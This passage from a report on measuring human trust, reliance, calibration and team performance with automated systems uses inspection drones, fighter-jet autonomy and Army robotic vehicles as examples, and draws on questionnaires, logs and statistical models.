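| Jian | 12 | Comparing operators' general attitude under two designs |
| McGrath's short form | 3 | Following changes in trust during a trial |
| Schaefer | 14 in the version best suited to automation | Comparing operators' estimates with the drones' logs |
| Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust | 16 | Robots or agents that people might judge morally |
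| Körber | 19 | Separating trust in the drones from trust in their makers |
| TOAST | 9 | Checking whether operators think they understand the drones after training |

Schaefer's scale uses percentages, so a company can compare operators' answers with its logs. If operators estimate that the software works properly 95% of the time and the logs show 80%, the operators are too optimistic. But an estimate of how often a machine works is a belief about its trustworthiness, not trust itself. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* also classifies TOAST as a measure of perceived trustworthiness, despite its name.

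The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust lets people skip questions that don't apply, so an operator who thinks a drone cannot be sincere doesn't have to rate its sincerity. If one operator skips the moral questions and another answers them, their averages are based on different questions, so researchers should compare only the parts that both completed.

Körber's scale was developed better than Jian's, but the HRI Scale Database's reviewers still give it a score of 62% in *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025). Körber defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to the system's actions, but the reviewers judged that the final questions don't capture that definition.

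Researchers wrote most of these scales for one person and one machine. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) addresses the concern that surveys developed for people or for automation may miss what is specific to mixed teams. The conference proceedings include a corrigendum to the study, which is worth reading before relying on its figures. Answers to a team questionnaire are hard to interpret because an operator who distrusts "the team" may distrust a drone, a colleague, or the way the two share information.

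A small experiment suggests that the choice of questions matters in teams. In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Heron and Lau (2026) had people solve puzzles with a talking robot. One version offered encouragement and help when it detected frustration, and the other mostly answered questions. People trusted the encouraging robot more, although they did not solve the puzzles reliably better with it. When communication broke down, ratings of how the interaction felt changed more than judgements of the robot's reliability. This was a pilot study, and assignment to groups was not fully random. Still, a company might find it cheaper to raise its drones' trust scores by making their messages friendlier than by improving their crack detection.

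### What a trust score supports

Suppose the drone company has the same operators try two control screens in random order and fill in the same questionnaire after each. If they consistently report more trust with one screen, that is reasonable evidence that the screen affected their attitude. Positively biased wording matters less here because it probably raises both scores. The operators' general liking for machines also stays the same, as does any wish to please an employer who wants the permission. *Improving Measurement of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams* (Ficke, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) lists this kind of social desirability among the limits of self-report.

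These protections don't apply when an authority compares a single score with a fixed pass mark. With a pass mark of 4.5 on the positive items of Jian's scale, the self-driving car that made no mistakes in Scharowski's experiment would have failed, because it scored 4.10. With a pass mark of 3 on the overall score, McGrath's bad phone-plan assistants would have passed on the long form and failed on the short one.

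A minimum score would also penalize operators who had noticed that the software misses cracks, while operators with good reason to trust the software could exceed a maximum. A sensible limit would depend on how well the drones perform each task and on what operators with a given score do. Until someone links scores on one fixed version of a questionnaire to rechecked photographs and missed cracks, the authority cannot tell whether 4.2 out of 5 is too low, too high or about right.

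## Measuring reliance and calibration

The drone company's logs could provide much of the evidence about operators' behaviour that its trust score of 4.2 doesn't. The software can record every crack mark an operator accepts or deletes, every photograph they open to check, and every switch to manual control. Logging doesn't interrupt operators as a questionnaire does, but the same action can have several causes.

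### Actions and their causes

The most obvious measure is how often a person accepts the system's advice. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, also recommend recording when operators hand over a task they could do themselves, when they take control back, and how quickly they react to alerts.

Another common measure is how often people check the system's work, but its meaning depends on their role. *How Can I Trust You?* treats leaving the automation on and watching the road less as signs of reliance in drivers of Level 3 cars. Watching the road less would be evidence of too much trust at Level 2, where the driver has to keep watching, but not at Level 3.

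Response time is harder to interpret because a quick reaction can indicate either trust or distrust. Ficke, Addis and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Trust in a Simulated Human Agent Team Task*, designed an hour-long rescue mission in which a participant works with drones and ground vehicles. They assume that participants who trust an agent less answer its messages faster, because they are alert for problems. But Patton (2023) writes in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* that operators whose system gives many false alarms take longer to respond, if they respond at all, so in their case a slow response indicates distrust.

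Ficke and colleagues also count accepting an agent's request for help as a sign of trust, although a participant might help because they doubt the agent can succeed alone. The team planned to check all these measures against questionnaires but was still collecting data when it described the method.

### Acting on alarms and accepting silence

Systems that raise alarms need two measures of acceptance. The researcher Joachim Meyer distinguishes *compliance*, which is acting on an alarm, from *reliance*, which is accepting that all is well when there is no alarm. His "reliance" is narrower than Lee and See's, which covers both. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* turns the distinction into two formulas:

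- compliance = flagged bags that the screener rejects / all bags the aid flags
- reliance = unflagged bags that the screener passes / all bags the aid leaves unflagged

Suppose the drone software examines 1,000 insulators and marks 40 as cracked. The operator orders repairs for 24 of the 40, so her compliance is 60%. She accepts 950 of the 960 unmarked insulators as sound, so her reliance in Meyer's sense is 99%. Overall she agrees with the software 97.4% of the time, but you couldn't tell from that figure alone that she rejects 40% of its alarms.

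The two measures also respond to different faults. Patton reports that false alarms make people less willing to act on an alarm, while missed targets make them less willing to assume that no alarm means no target. If compliance falls after a software update, the company should look for false alarms. But neither measure shows whether the operator was right. If 16 of the 40 marks were only shadows, an operator who rejected exactly those 16 would have made no mistakes.

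### Telling right answers from wrong ones

To measure calibration, investigators need to know when the system was right. Suppose two operators each review 100 of the system's verdicts of "cracked" or "sound", and 80 are right. An operator who rejects a wrong verdict gets the right answer, because there are only two possible verdicts.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted | 78 of 80 | 75 of 80 |
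| Wrong verdicts accepted | 15 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| All verdicts accepted | 93% | 80% |
| Over-reliance (share of wrong verdicts accepted) | 75% | 25% |
| Under-reliance (share of right verdicts rejected) | 2.5% | 6.25% |
| Correct final decisions | 83 | 90 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.29 | 2.21 |

Operator A accepts three out of every four of the software's wrong verdicts and gets only 83 answers right, compared with 90 for B and 80 for the software alone. A count of acceptances would not show this difference, and would suggest only that A trusts the software more, because A relies on it more.

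The last row comes from signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from their general readiness to say yes. Here a hit is accepting a right verdict and a false alarm is accepting a wrong one:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 97.5% becomes 1.96. For A, d′ is 1.960 − 0.674 = 1.29, and for B it is 1.534 − (−0.674) = 2.21. An operator who accepts right and wrong verdicts at the same rate has a d′ of 0, however many they accept.

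B is well calibrated, but not because B's 80% acceptance rate matches the software's 80% accuracy. An operator who accepted 80 of the 100 verdicts at random would typically accept 64 right ones and 16 wrong ones, and would make only 68 correct decisions, compared with 80 for an operator who accepted every verdict.

Sensitivity also depends on eyesight and experience. B may be better at spotting cracks, and would then have a high d′ even without knowing how accurate the software was. To study calibration separately, the company could compare each operator's estimate of the software's accuracy with the logs, as Schaefer's questionnaire allows.

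Errors are also scarce when the software is good. B's 25% comes from only 20 wrong verdicts, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 49%. If the software were right 99% of the time, the company would need about 2,000 verdicts to collect 20 wrong ones. It could speed this up by planting wrong verdicts on photographs whose answers it knows, though operators who learn of the test may check more carefully than usual.

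### Who changed their mind

Accepting a verdict doesn't always mean relying on it, because the operator might have reached the same answer alone. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people answer before they see the AI's advice and again afterwards. They count only two kinds of case, as *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) explains:

- relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the person switches to the right answer / cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right
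- relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person keeps the right answer / cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

Ideally, both ratios equal 1, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes. Suppose an operator judges 100 photographs before seeing the software's verdicts.

| First answers | Photographs | What the operator does next |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | Keeps her answer |
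| Both wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer |
| Operator wrong, software right | 20 | Switches on 15, so RAIR = 0.75 |
| Operator right, software wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer on 6, so RSR = 0.60 |

She ends up agreeing with the software on 89 photographs, but she had agreed on 70 of them from the start. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore also uses a "switch fraction", the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the system's answer. She switched on 19 of her 30 initial disagreements, so her switch fraction is 63%.

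Her final answers were right on 81 photographs, while she got 70 right by herself and the software got 80. With both ratios at 1, she would have got 90 right. The ratios show that she lost the other nine by keeping five wrong answers that the software could have corrected and giving up four right ones.

The method suits a trial better than daily work. Judging every photograph beforehand takes up most of the time the software is supposed to save, and operators who have committed to an answer may be more reluctant to change it. The method also can't be used for continuous control, since a pilot has no separate first answer to compare with each movement of an autopilot.

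### How well stated trust predicts reliance

Trust scores do not predict reliance closely enough for the authority to replace this counting with a short questionnaire. In a review, Patton collected 25 correlations between people's trust ratings and how much they used automation or followed its advice. The correlations averaged 0.15, so trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in behaviour. They ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, but the highest came from only six participants. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), the published version of the review, concludes that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. It also reports that improving a system's reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use.

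Newer results vary just as widely. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, trust correlated with how often people followed an aid that helped them manoeuvre safely, at 0.59 in one group and 0.67 in another. Ranes and colleagues found no significant link between trust and use among 17 Army aviators, who each managed four simulated flying tasks at once and could automate any of them. The aviators were more likely to accept a prompt to automate a task when their workload was high. They also used automation about equally whether it was 70% or 90% reliable, so their use didn't reflect its trustworthiness either.

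A study that size would probably miss a weak correlation, because detecting a between-person correlation of 0.15 with 80% power takes about 350 participants. The aviators' results are therefore compatible with Patton's average, but they show that a trust score cannot replace the logs in that kind of work.

A correlation can also change sign depending on how researchers group the participants. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people checked factual claims with an AI's help, and trust correlated at 0.425 with following its advice. Yet within each of three groups, which received different explanations or none, the correlation was negative, from −0.17 to −0.35. This can happen if the groups with higher average trust also followed the AI more. The positive correlation would then reflect differences between the groups, not a tendency for more trusting people within a group to follow advice more.

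The name of the scale is also uncertain. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same figures but calls the ratings "subjective reliance" instead of trust. A reviewer searching only for studies of trust could miss this paper, and one who found both papers might count the same data twice.

Self-confidence and workload probably explain part of the gap between how much people trust automation and how much they use it. Patton's experiments, like those Lee and See reviewed, linked people's use of automation to how much they trusted it compared with themselves. Hoff and Bashir add that trust matters less when people have little freedom to choose or can't tell how much the automation is helping.

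People's ratings sometimes show what they have noticed better than their behaviour does. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated an unhelpful assistant only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. They had evidently noticed that it was poor, but a researcher would have needed their ratings to see this and a log of their acceptances to see how often they still followed it.

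### Does proof of quality change behaviour?

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, tested whether evidence of quality affects trust differently from behaviour. They asked 520 people to imagine inheriting €100,000 and decide how much of it an advisor should invest. One group had a human advisor and the others had a robo-advisor, a program that invests by itself. Some participants with a robo-advisor read that an outside body had certified it, while others read that it had passed formal verification, a mathematical proof that software behaves as specified for every possible input.

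| Robo-advisor | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Formally verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |

Trust hardly differed between the three. Investment rose with the strength of the assurance, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.54), nor were they in a rank-based test. Participants also favoured round sums, so a few people moving from one popular amount to another could shift the median by thousands of euros. Tausch and colleagues suggest that verification may influence behaviour without people realising it, but the experiment doesn't show that formal verification changes investment.

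The study found a moderate correlation (0.46) between trust and investment. Participants chose how much to invest before they rated their trust, so some may have adjusted the rating to fit the choice. No real money was at stake either, so the result is weak evidence of how people would treat their savings.

News about the advisor's results affected trust much more than either kind of assurance did. Half the participants then read that the advisor had gained 10% a year, and the other half read that it had lost 3%. Trust was far higher after a gain, even though the text said market conditions were partly responsible.

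### Modelling trust over time

Trust changes with results, so a single rating soon goes out of date. In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant and rate their trust repeatedly. They fitted a regression that predicts trust from recent performance and recent faults. Including earlier trials lets the regression reproduce a common pattern, in which trust drops after a fault and then recovers over several trials.

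*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) uses a similar linear model for people who watch a robot clear a table. The model multiplies the previous level of trust by one number and adds another, with some random variation. The two numbers depend on whether the robot succeeded, failed or the person had to stop it. If a failure multiplied trust by 0.7 and added 0.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, trust would fall from 6 to 4.5, but only from 2 to 1.7. In the study's data, failures also tended to lower trust most where it was highest.

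Guo and Yang's *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) describes trust with a Beta distribution, which spreads probability over the values between 0 and 1. Its shape depends on two numbers, α for favourable evidence and β for unfavourable evidence. A success adds a weight to α and a failure adds a different weight to β. The expected level of trust is:

expected trust = α / (α + β)

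Suppose an operator starts with α = 8 and β = 2, so expected trust is 8/10 = 0.80, and each success adds 1 to α while each failure adds 3 to β. If the drone succeeds, trust rises to 9/11, or about 0.82. If it fails instead, trust drops to 8/13, or about 0.62. The failure changes trust about ten times as much as the success.

For an experienced operator with α = 80 and β = 20, trust also starts at 0.80, but the same failure lowers it only to 80/103, or about 0.78. In the model, two operators with the same trust score can therefore respond differently to a failure if they have seen different amounts of evidence.

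The weights also determine where trust settles. If the drone succeeds 95% of the time, this operator's trust settles near 0.95 / (0.95 + 3 × 0.05), or 0.86. With equal weights it would settle at 0.95. The model predicts a rating on a rescaled questionnaire, not the operator's estimate of the drone's success rate, so a rating of 0.86 does not show that the operator under-trusts the drone.

According to *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021), Guo and Yang tested their model on data from 39 people working with four drones in a simulated surveillance mission. The model's typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, small enough for it to follow large rises and falls in stated trust.

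Power-line inspection would be a harder test for the model, which updates after each success or failure, because operators can react only to failures they notice. They see a false alarm as soon as they open the photograph, but a missed crack may stay hidden until the insulator breaks. The basic model also gives every failure the same weight, so a clipped branch counts as much as a crash. Because trust is only weakly linked to reliance, even a perfect forecast of trust would give the authority a poor prediction of reliance.

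### Eyes, hearts and brain signals

Sensors can monitor an operator continuously without questions. Eye tracking has the simplest rationale, since people who trust a system should feel less need to watch it. Patton found an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and looking at the automation, but that average combines only three correlations, from one study of 35 people and another of six. Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*, pooled three experiments and found that people looked at the automation less when they trusted its performance more. Trust in its process or purpose was not linked to where they looked.

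Workload can produce the same change in gaze. Patton describes a study in which people looked at an automated task less when they had more to do, although their trust stayed the same. In another study, people looked less as workload rose even though their trust fell, while a simple reading of the eye data would suggest that it had risen. A drone operator who stops looking at one screen may trust that drone or may be too busy with the other four.

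Heart rate and skin conductance, which rises with sweating, have a similar problem. Ficke and colleagues record both because these signals could show more precisely when trust shifts. Ranes and colleagues regard such signals as measures of arousal, which is closer to stress than to trust. They also recorded heartbeats and eye movements, but intended to use them as signs of workload and perceived risk.

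Studies of simulated human-autonomy teams have also found correlations between trust and breathing rate, pupil size and the strength of certain brain waves. Mental effort affects all of these, and pupils also respond to light. A correlation in one laboratory task therefore doesn't show that the same signal would indicate trust in a cockpit.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has made such measurements in flight. Its Air Combat Evolution programme set out to measure, calibrate, increase and predict trust, according to DARPA's *ACE* page. The AI flies a close-range dogfight while the pilot manages the wider battle. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes two-seat L-29 training jets with cockpit sensors that record pilots' physiological responses. The agency says only that these give researchers "clues" about whether the pilot trusts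 the AI.

Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, report an experiment with nine pilots and nine short live-flight scenarios. They recorded eye movements, mental workload and performance on the battle-management task. They used these measurements and data from the aircraft's controls to derive three possible indicators of trust: whether the pilot disengaged the autonomy, how much the pilot cross-checked it, and how hard the pilot was working. They compared the indicators with questionnaires but left classifying a pilot's trust as too high, too low or appropriate for later work.

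Workload is a risky indicator of trust in a dogfight because hard turns, an approaching opponent and the battle-management task also raise workload. *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, a University of Iowa thesis, investigated which phases of combat manoeuvring raise or lower workload while an AI pilot is in control. Without that baseline, an analyst could mistake the higher workload of a demanding phase for a loss of trust.

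In a later experiment, *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) measured gaze, head position, workload, performance and trust during live manoeuvres. The autonomous agents' control of the aircraft was only simulated. A system that helped pilots divide their attention improved performance, raised trust and lowered workload. Since trust and workload changed together, a shift in gaze or heart rate between the two conditions could have come from either.

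The Air Force and DARPA have also modified F-16s so that the pilot can change between human and AI control with a switch. Researchers can easily log each use of the switch and, after landing, ask pilots why they took over. To find out whether a bodily signal adds information, they could vary the AI's reliability while keeping the manoeuvres equally demanding, then vary the demands while keeping reliability constant. A signal of trust should change with the AI's reliability and stay much the same when only the flying gets harder.

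## Measuring the team and adjusting autonomy during operation

Measuring the drones and the operator's trust separately doesn't show how well the operator and drones work together. The aviation authority needs to know how many cracks one operator and five drones miss together. A good operator with good software can still miss more cracks than the software would alone.

### Good parts, poor team

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people made decisions after seeing an AI's prediction. The setup and the AI's accuracy were the same in both tasks shown here.

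| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI helped people spot fake reviews, but they would have done better if they had accepted all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

If the human and the AI make unrelated errors, both are wrong on 12% of the reviews (0.45 × 0.27) and 5% of the birds (0.19 × 0.27). Someone who always knew which of them to believe would score 88% on the reviews and 95% on the birds. The bird teams achieved most of the possible gain, while the review teams scored lower than the AI alone.

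A team gains less from combining judgments when the partners make the same errors. If low sun hides the same cracks from the software and the operator, a second look adds little. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) models two limits on this gain, with one number for how strongly the partners' errors coincide and another for how well their confidence reflects their accuracy.

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone when the person was the stronger partner (*g* = 0.46), but worse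 than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54).

Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. An update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis* covers 420 papers on generative AI, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone (effect size 0.53) but worse than the better partner alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage.

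In the update, teams did better when the person and the AI had separate subtasks (p = 0.031 for the comparison with the better partner). In 2024, only three experiments had assigned subtasks in advance, too few to show a clear effect. The newer result is only a correlation, since experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways. But it gives the drone company a reason to test having the software handle clear photographs and the operator handle doubtful ones, instead of having both judge everything.

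Comparing a team with its better member is a strict test, and slightly biased against the team. If a person and an AI are equally good, one of them will score higher by luck, and researchers will compare the team with that higher score. The comparison also matters less where the law requires a person to decide, because using the AI alone isn't an option.

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats outperforming both partners as a yes-or-no property of a team on a particular task and dataset. An authority could use such a test, but a pass on photographs taken at noon wouldn't show that the team outperforms both partners when the sun is low. The authority would also need to set a minimum margin, because a team that beats its better member by one crack in 10,000 would pass.

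### Five measurements of a whole team

Joint performance shows that a team is doing badly but not why. The authority could take four other measurements in the same trial.

| Measure | How to take it with five drones | What could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint performance | Count missed cracks for the team, the operator alone and the software alone | Unusually easy photographs |
| Situation awareness | Freeze a simulation, cover the screens, and ask which drones are hovering, why, and which will need help next | Operators memorise the screen if they expect a freeze |
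| Workload | Ask for ratings of effort, or time how fast the operator responds to an occasional beep | The beep adds work |
| Coordination | Log who hands which task to whom, and how often the operator takes one back | Some teams need little coordination |
| Recovery from failure | Cause a fault without warning, then time the steps until normal work resumes | Operators expect a fault during a trial |

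Recovery time is more useful when split into the time to notice a fault and the time to fix it. One operator might notice a fault after 5 seconds and take 60 to fix it, while another notices after 40 seconds and takes 25. Both recover in 65 seconds, but the first needs better controls and the second needs a better alert.

The measurements are also easier to interpret together. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* describes three kinds of failing team. In a "rogue" team, the machine intrudes so much that it overloads the person. In an "incompetent" team, the person makes poor decisions given how reliable the machine is. In a "pseudo" team, the person doesn't trust the machine, and checking the machine may overload them. Workload can be high in both rogue and pseudo teams, but the logs would show many interruptions by the drones in a rogue team and many rechecks by the operator in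 a pseudo team.

### Rating a machine as a crew member

Airlines rate how well pilots work together. One rating system, NOTECHS, covers cooperation, management, situation awareness and decision making, and describes behaviours an observer can look for, such as offering help or stating the plan. Matessa (2017) adapts NOTECHS to teams that include machines in *Using a Crew Resource Management Framework to Develop Human-Autonomy Teaming Measures*, a presentation published by NASA. The adaptation is called CMSD, after the initials of the four categories.

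Each machine gets a three-part code. M is its level, from 1 to 10, on the revised version of Sheridan and Verplank's list. S is 1 if the machine perceives the situation, 2 if it understands it and 3 if it predicts what will happen. D is 1 for identifying a problem, 2 for generating options, 3 for selecting one and 4 for reviewing the outcome. Letters on the links between team members show whether they cooperate, command, monitor or ask each other for options.

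In one of Matessa's examples, an uncrewed aircraft detects traffic and proposes a manoeuvre to its operator on the ground. If the operator doesn't react in time, the aircraft carries it out. This system has the code S3/M6/D3. A system that only shows the operator an arc of possible avoidance routes has the code S3/M3/D2. Both predict a conflict equally far ahead, so their codes differ only in the M and D parts, which cover what happens after the prediction.

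Designers can use the categories to find gaps. Another example is an airliner with one pilot aboard and a colleague on the ground. The automation detects a fuel imbalance, diagnoses a leak and manages the fuel, while a planning program prepares a diversion. Matessa maps what the people and systems request from one another, and a tester could write a scenario for each request to check whether the exchange takes place.

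The code is less suitable for grading because its numbers are only ranks. It also describes what a machine does but not how well it does it, so an aircraft that often predicts the wrong path for other traffic would still get S3. Matessa called the measures quantitative but had applied them to only a few cases, and listed more cases as the next step.

### The Army's trust toolkit

The US Army Research Laboratory is building software, the Human-Autonomy Teaming Trust Toolkit (HAT3), that tracks trust in a team continuously. *Assessing Human-Autonomy Teams* (Brewer, 2023) describes the toolkit as of October 2023. One module had 10 questionnaires about trust and 30 about related matters. Another analysed who talks to whom, how much and in what kinds of words. A module for heart rate and pupil size was in progress, and the laboratory planned others for eye movements, use of the controls and facial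 expressions.

The laboratory's researchers had already combined several such measures in a 2020 exercise at Fort Carson, Colorado, described in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022). Soldiers inside an armoured vehicle controlled armed robotic vehicles during live-fire gunnery. Four crews each completed seven scored engagements and reached the qualifying score in 23 of the 28. The least experienced crew had four of the five failures, because it was slow to identify and hit targets.

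Trust was much lower than one might expect from these scores. On a scale from 1 to 7, the operators who drove the robots rated the robots' trustworthiness at 1.57 on average, and the gunners rated it at 3.50. In reviews after the exercise, soldiers said they were unsure how reliable the new systems were. The robots' autonomous mode had a speed limit for safety.

The soldiers did many of the tasks by hand, so the gunnery scores mostly measure how well people can drive and shoot by remote control. Reporting only the scores would have made the human-automation team look successful, although the crews barely used the automation.

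The gunners also distrusted the robots' self-driving without having used it. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the gunners picked up this attitude from the operators. Averaging the crew's ratings would treat both groups' ratings as if they came from experience. *Team and Individual Trust Progression for Human-Autonomy Teaming* used a simulation with 22 teams and collected separate reports of trust in the human partner, the robots, a superior and the team. Separate reports should make it easier to trace how one team member's trust influences another's.

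The researchers also analysed transcripts of four gunnery runs. Words about perception, such as "look" and "heard", made up about 4% of the speech in the lowest-scoring run and 6–8% in the others. The researchers suggest that the share of such words could indicate how well a team is functioning. Four runs are too few to establish that, and the higher share could be a result of success, because a crew that finds more targets has more sightings to report.

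### Who can support whom

Interdependence analysis starts with the task and identifies who can do each step and who could help. Matthew Johnson and colleagues developed it as part of a method called Coactive Design. They look for places where one partner's work depends on the other's, then work out what the partners need to support each other. *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2024) lists three requirements. Partners must be able to observe each other's state, predict each other's actions and direct each other's behaviour.

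Applied to the power-line drones, part of an analysis might look like this.

| Step | Who does it | Who can help | What the help requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly round a tree | Drone, reliably | Operator, by rejecting a bad route | A preview of the route, with time to respond |
| Judge a photograph taken in low sun | Software, unreliably | Operator, by checking it | A label showing which photographs had poor light |
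| Get past a crane | Operator | Drone, by holding still and showing the obstacle | Controls for drawing a new route |

The second row shows a problem that "level 4" would hide. The operator can help, but doesn't know which photographs need it unless the software labels them.

Engineers have used the method on humanoid robots. *Authoring and Operating Humanoid Behaviors On the Fly using Coactive Design Principles* (2023) divides opening a door into small steps and colours each by how well it works, from green (usually works) to red (never works, or doesn't exist yet). Arrows connect steps that depend on one another, so a designer can see which later steps an unreliable one will affect.

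*A Fast, Autonomous, Bipedal Walking Behavior over Rapid Regions* (2022) describes a walking robot whose operator sets the destination while software plans the path and each footstep. The robot shows the operator both plans and waits for approval. Once the planners work well enough, the engineers can let the robot replan as it walks, with the operator intervening only when needed. Engineers can use the analysis to decide where to put checkpoints and the robot's record to decide when to remove them.

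Team IHMC used Coactive Design to build its operator interface for the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) cites a later analysis of how the method led to the team's success. But we can't tell from one team's success how it would have done with a different method.

Interdependence can also be counted. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) defines it as a pair of actions in which one agent creates a condition that another agent's later action needs. In its cooking example, one agent puts down an onion and the other picks it up. The exchange is "constructive" if the onion ends up in the finished dish and the agents aren't just passing it back and forth. The count measures cooperation rather than efficiency, since a cook who can reach both the onions and the pot may be faster without help.

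### Teammates or tools

Researchers disagree about whether a machine can be a teammate. Johnson and Alonso Vera argue for building machines with teamwork skills. They want these skills to influence which AI capabilities engineers build, according to *Roots and Requirements for Collaborative AIs* (2023). Brewer and colleagues likewise expect that autonomous agents may eventually become interdependent team members instead of tools.

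Ben Shneiderman, who proposed separate axes for automation and human control, prefers powerful tools that people direct. Those on his side of the argument say that calling a machine a teammate encourages people to expect understanding and responsibility that it doesn't have. If a drone misses a crack, the operator, the company or the manufacturer must take responsibility.

The two views lead to different measurements. Someone who sees the drones as teammates would measure whether they share information at the right time, detect when the operator is struggling and adjust to help. Brewer's toolkit was also due to get a scale for team cohesion. Someone who sees the drones as tools would measure how accurately the operator works with them, how predictable they are, and how quickly the operator can stop them.

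Observability, predictability and directability suit both the view of a drone as a teammate and the view of it as a tool, because people also want to see and control what a tool is doing. The views conflict more when a drone refuses an order to fly close to a tree, since a good teammate should object to a dangerous order but a tool that disobeys has arguably failed. The authority could avoid this conflict by listing the orders a drone may refuse and testing whether it refuses only those.

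Cohesion is harder to justify as a requirement. Friendlier messages raised trust in Heron and Lau's puzzle-solving robot without reliably improving results, and they might raise cohesion without reliably improving results either. The tool view's measures should therefore come first in the drone case, since they relate directly to missed cracks and collisions. The teammate view becomes useful if the drones start adapting to the operator, for example by holding back a minor alert while the operator is busy. In that case, someone has to measure how often the drones hold back an alert that mattered.

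### Changing the division of work during a task

In *adaptive automation*, the system changes how much it does during operation. A drone might ask the operator to approve each detour when the workload is light, but choose its own detours when the operator is overloaded. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) finds that studies based on interdependence rely on fixed boundaries between tasks and often overlook this adaptation.

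The system needs a trigger for adjusting autonomy, and each candidate has a weakness. High operator workload, which seems a natural reason to give the drones more to do, may be the result of their navigation failing. The system would then give more decisions to the part that isn't working.

Performance is a more direct trigger, but measuring it can be slow. If the company checks the operator with one planted photograph every five minutes, it needs 50 minutes to collect ten answers, and the difficult period may be over by then.

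Estimated trust is even harder to use, because the right response depends on whether the trust is deserved. The software could ask for more checks if the operator trusts it too much, or show its recent record if the operator trusts it too little. Even with the typical error of 0.072 in Guo and Yang's model, about one estimate in six would be wrong by more than 0.1 if the errors follow a bell curve, so a system that reacted to mismatches of that size would often be reacting to errors in its own estimates.

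Switching also takes effort. Suppose the drones take over a task the operator could do in 20 seconds, but the operator needs 15 seconds to adjust when they take it and another 15 when they give it back. The switch adds a net 10 seconds to the operator's work.

A system with a single threshold may switch back and forth. If drones take over whenever measured workload exceeds 70 out of 100, readings of 69, 72, 68 and 71 cause three switches. A common remedy is to use two thresholds, so that the drones take over above 80 and give the work back below 60.

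The operator may also lose track of who is doing what. The officer in the second Patriot shooting apparently did, even though nobody had changed the mode without his knowledge, and the mistake is easier to make when a system changes its own mode. Designers can reduce the risk by having the system announce each change, switch modes only between tasks and let the operator refuse. They can also leave every change to the operator, who then always knows about it but has one more job when he is busiest.

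To test a trigger, the company could compare it with a fixed division of work and with a version that switches equally often but at random times. If random switching works just as well, the measurements behind the trigger add nothing.

### The F-16 that pulls itself up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters drastically changes the division of work between pilot and automation. It does nothing for almost the whole flight, then takes complete control when a crash is imminent. Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious from the force of a turn. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

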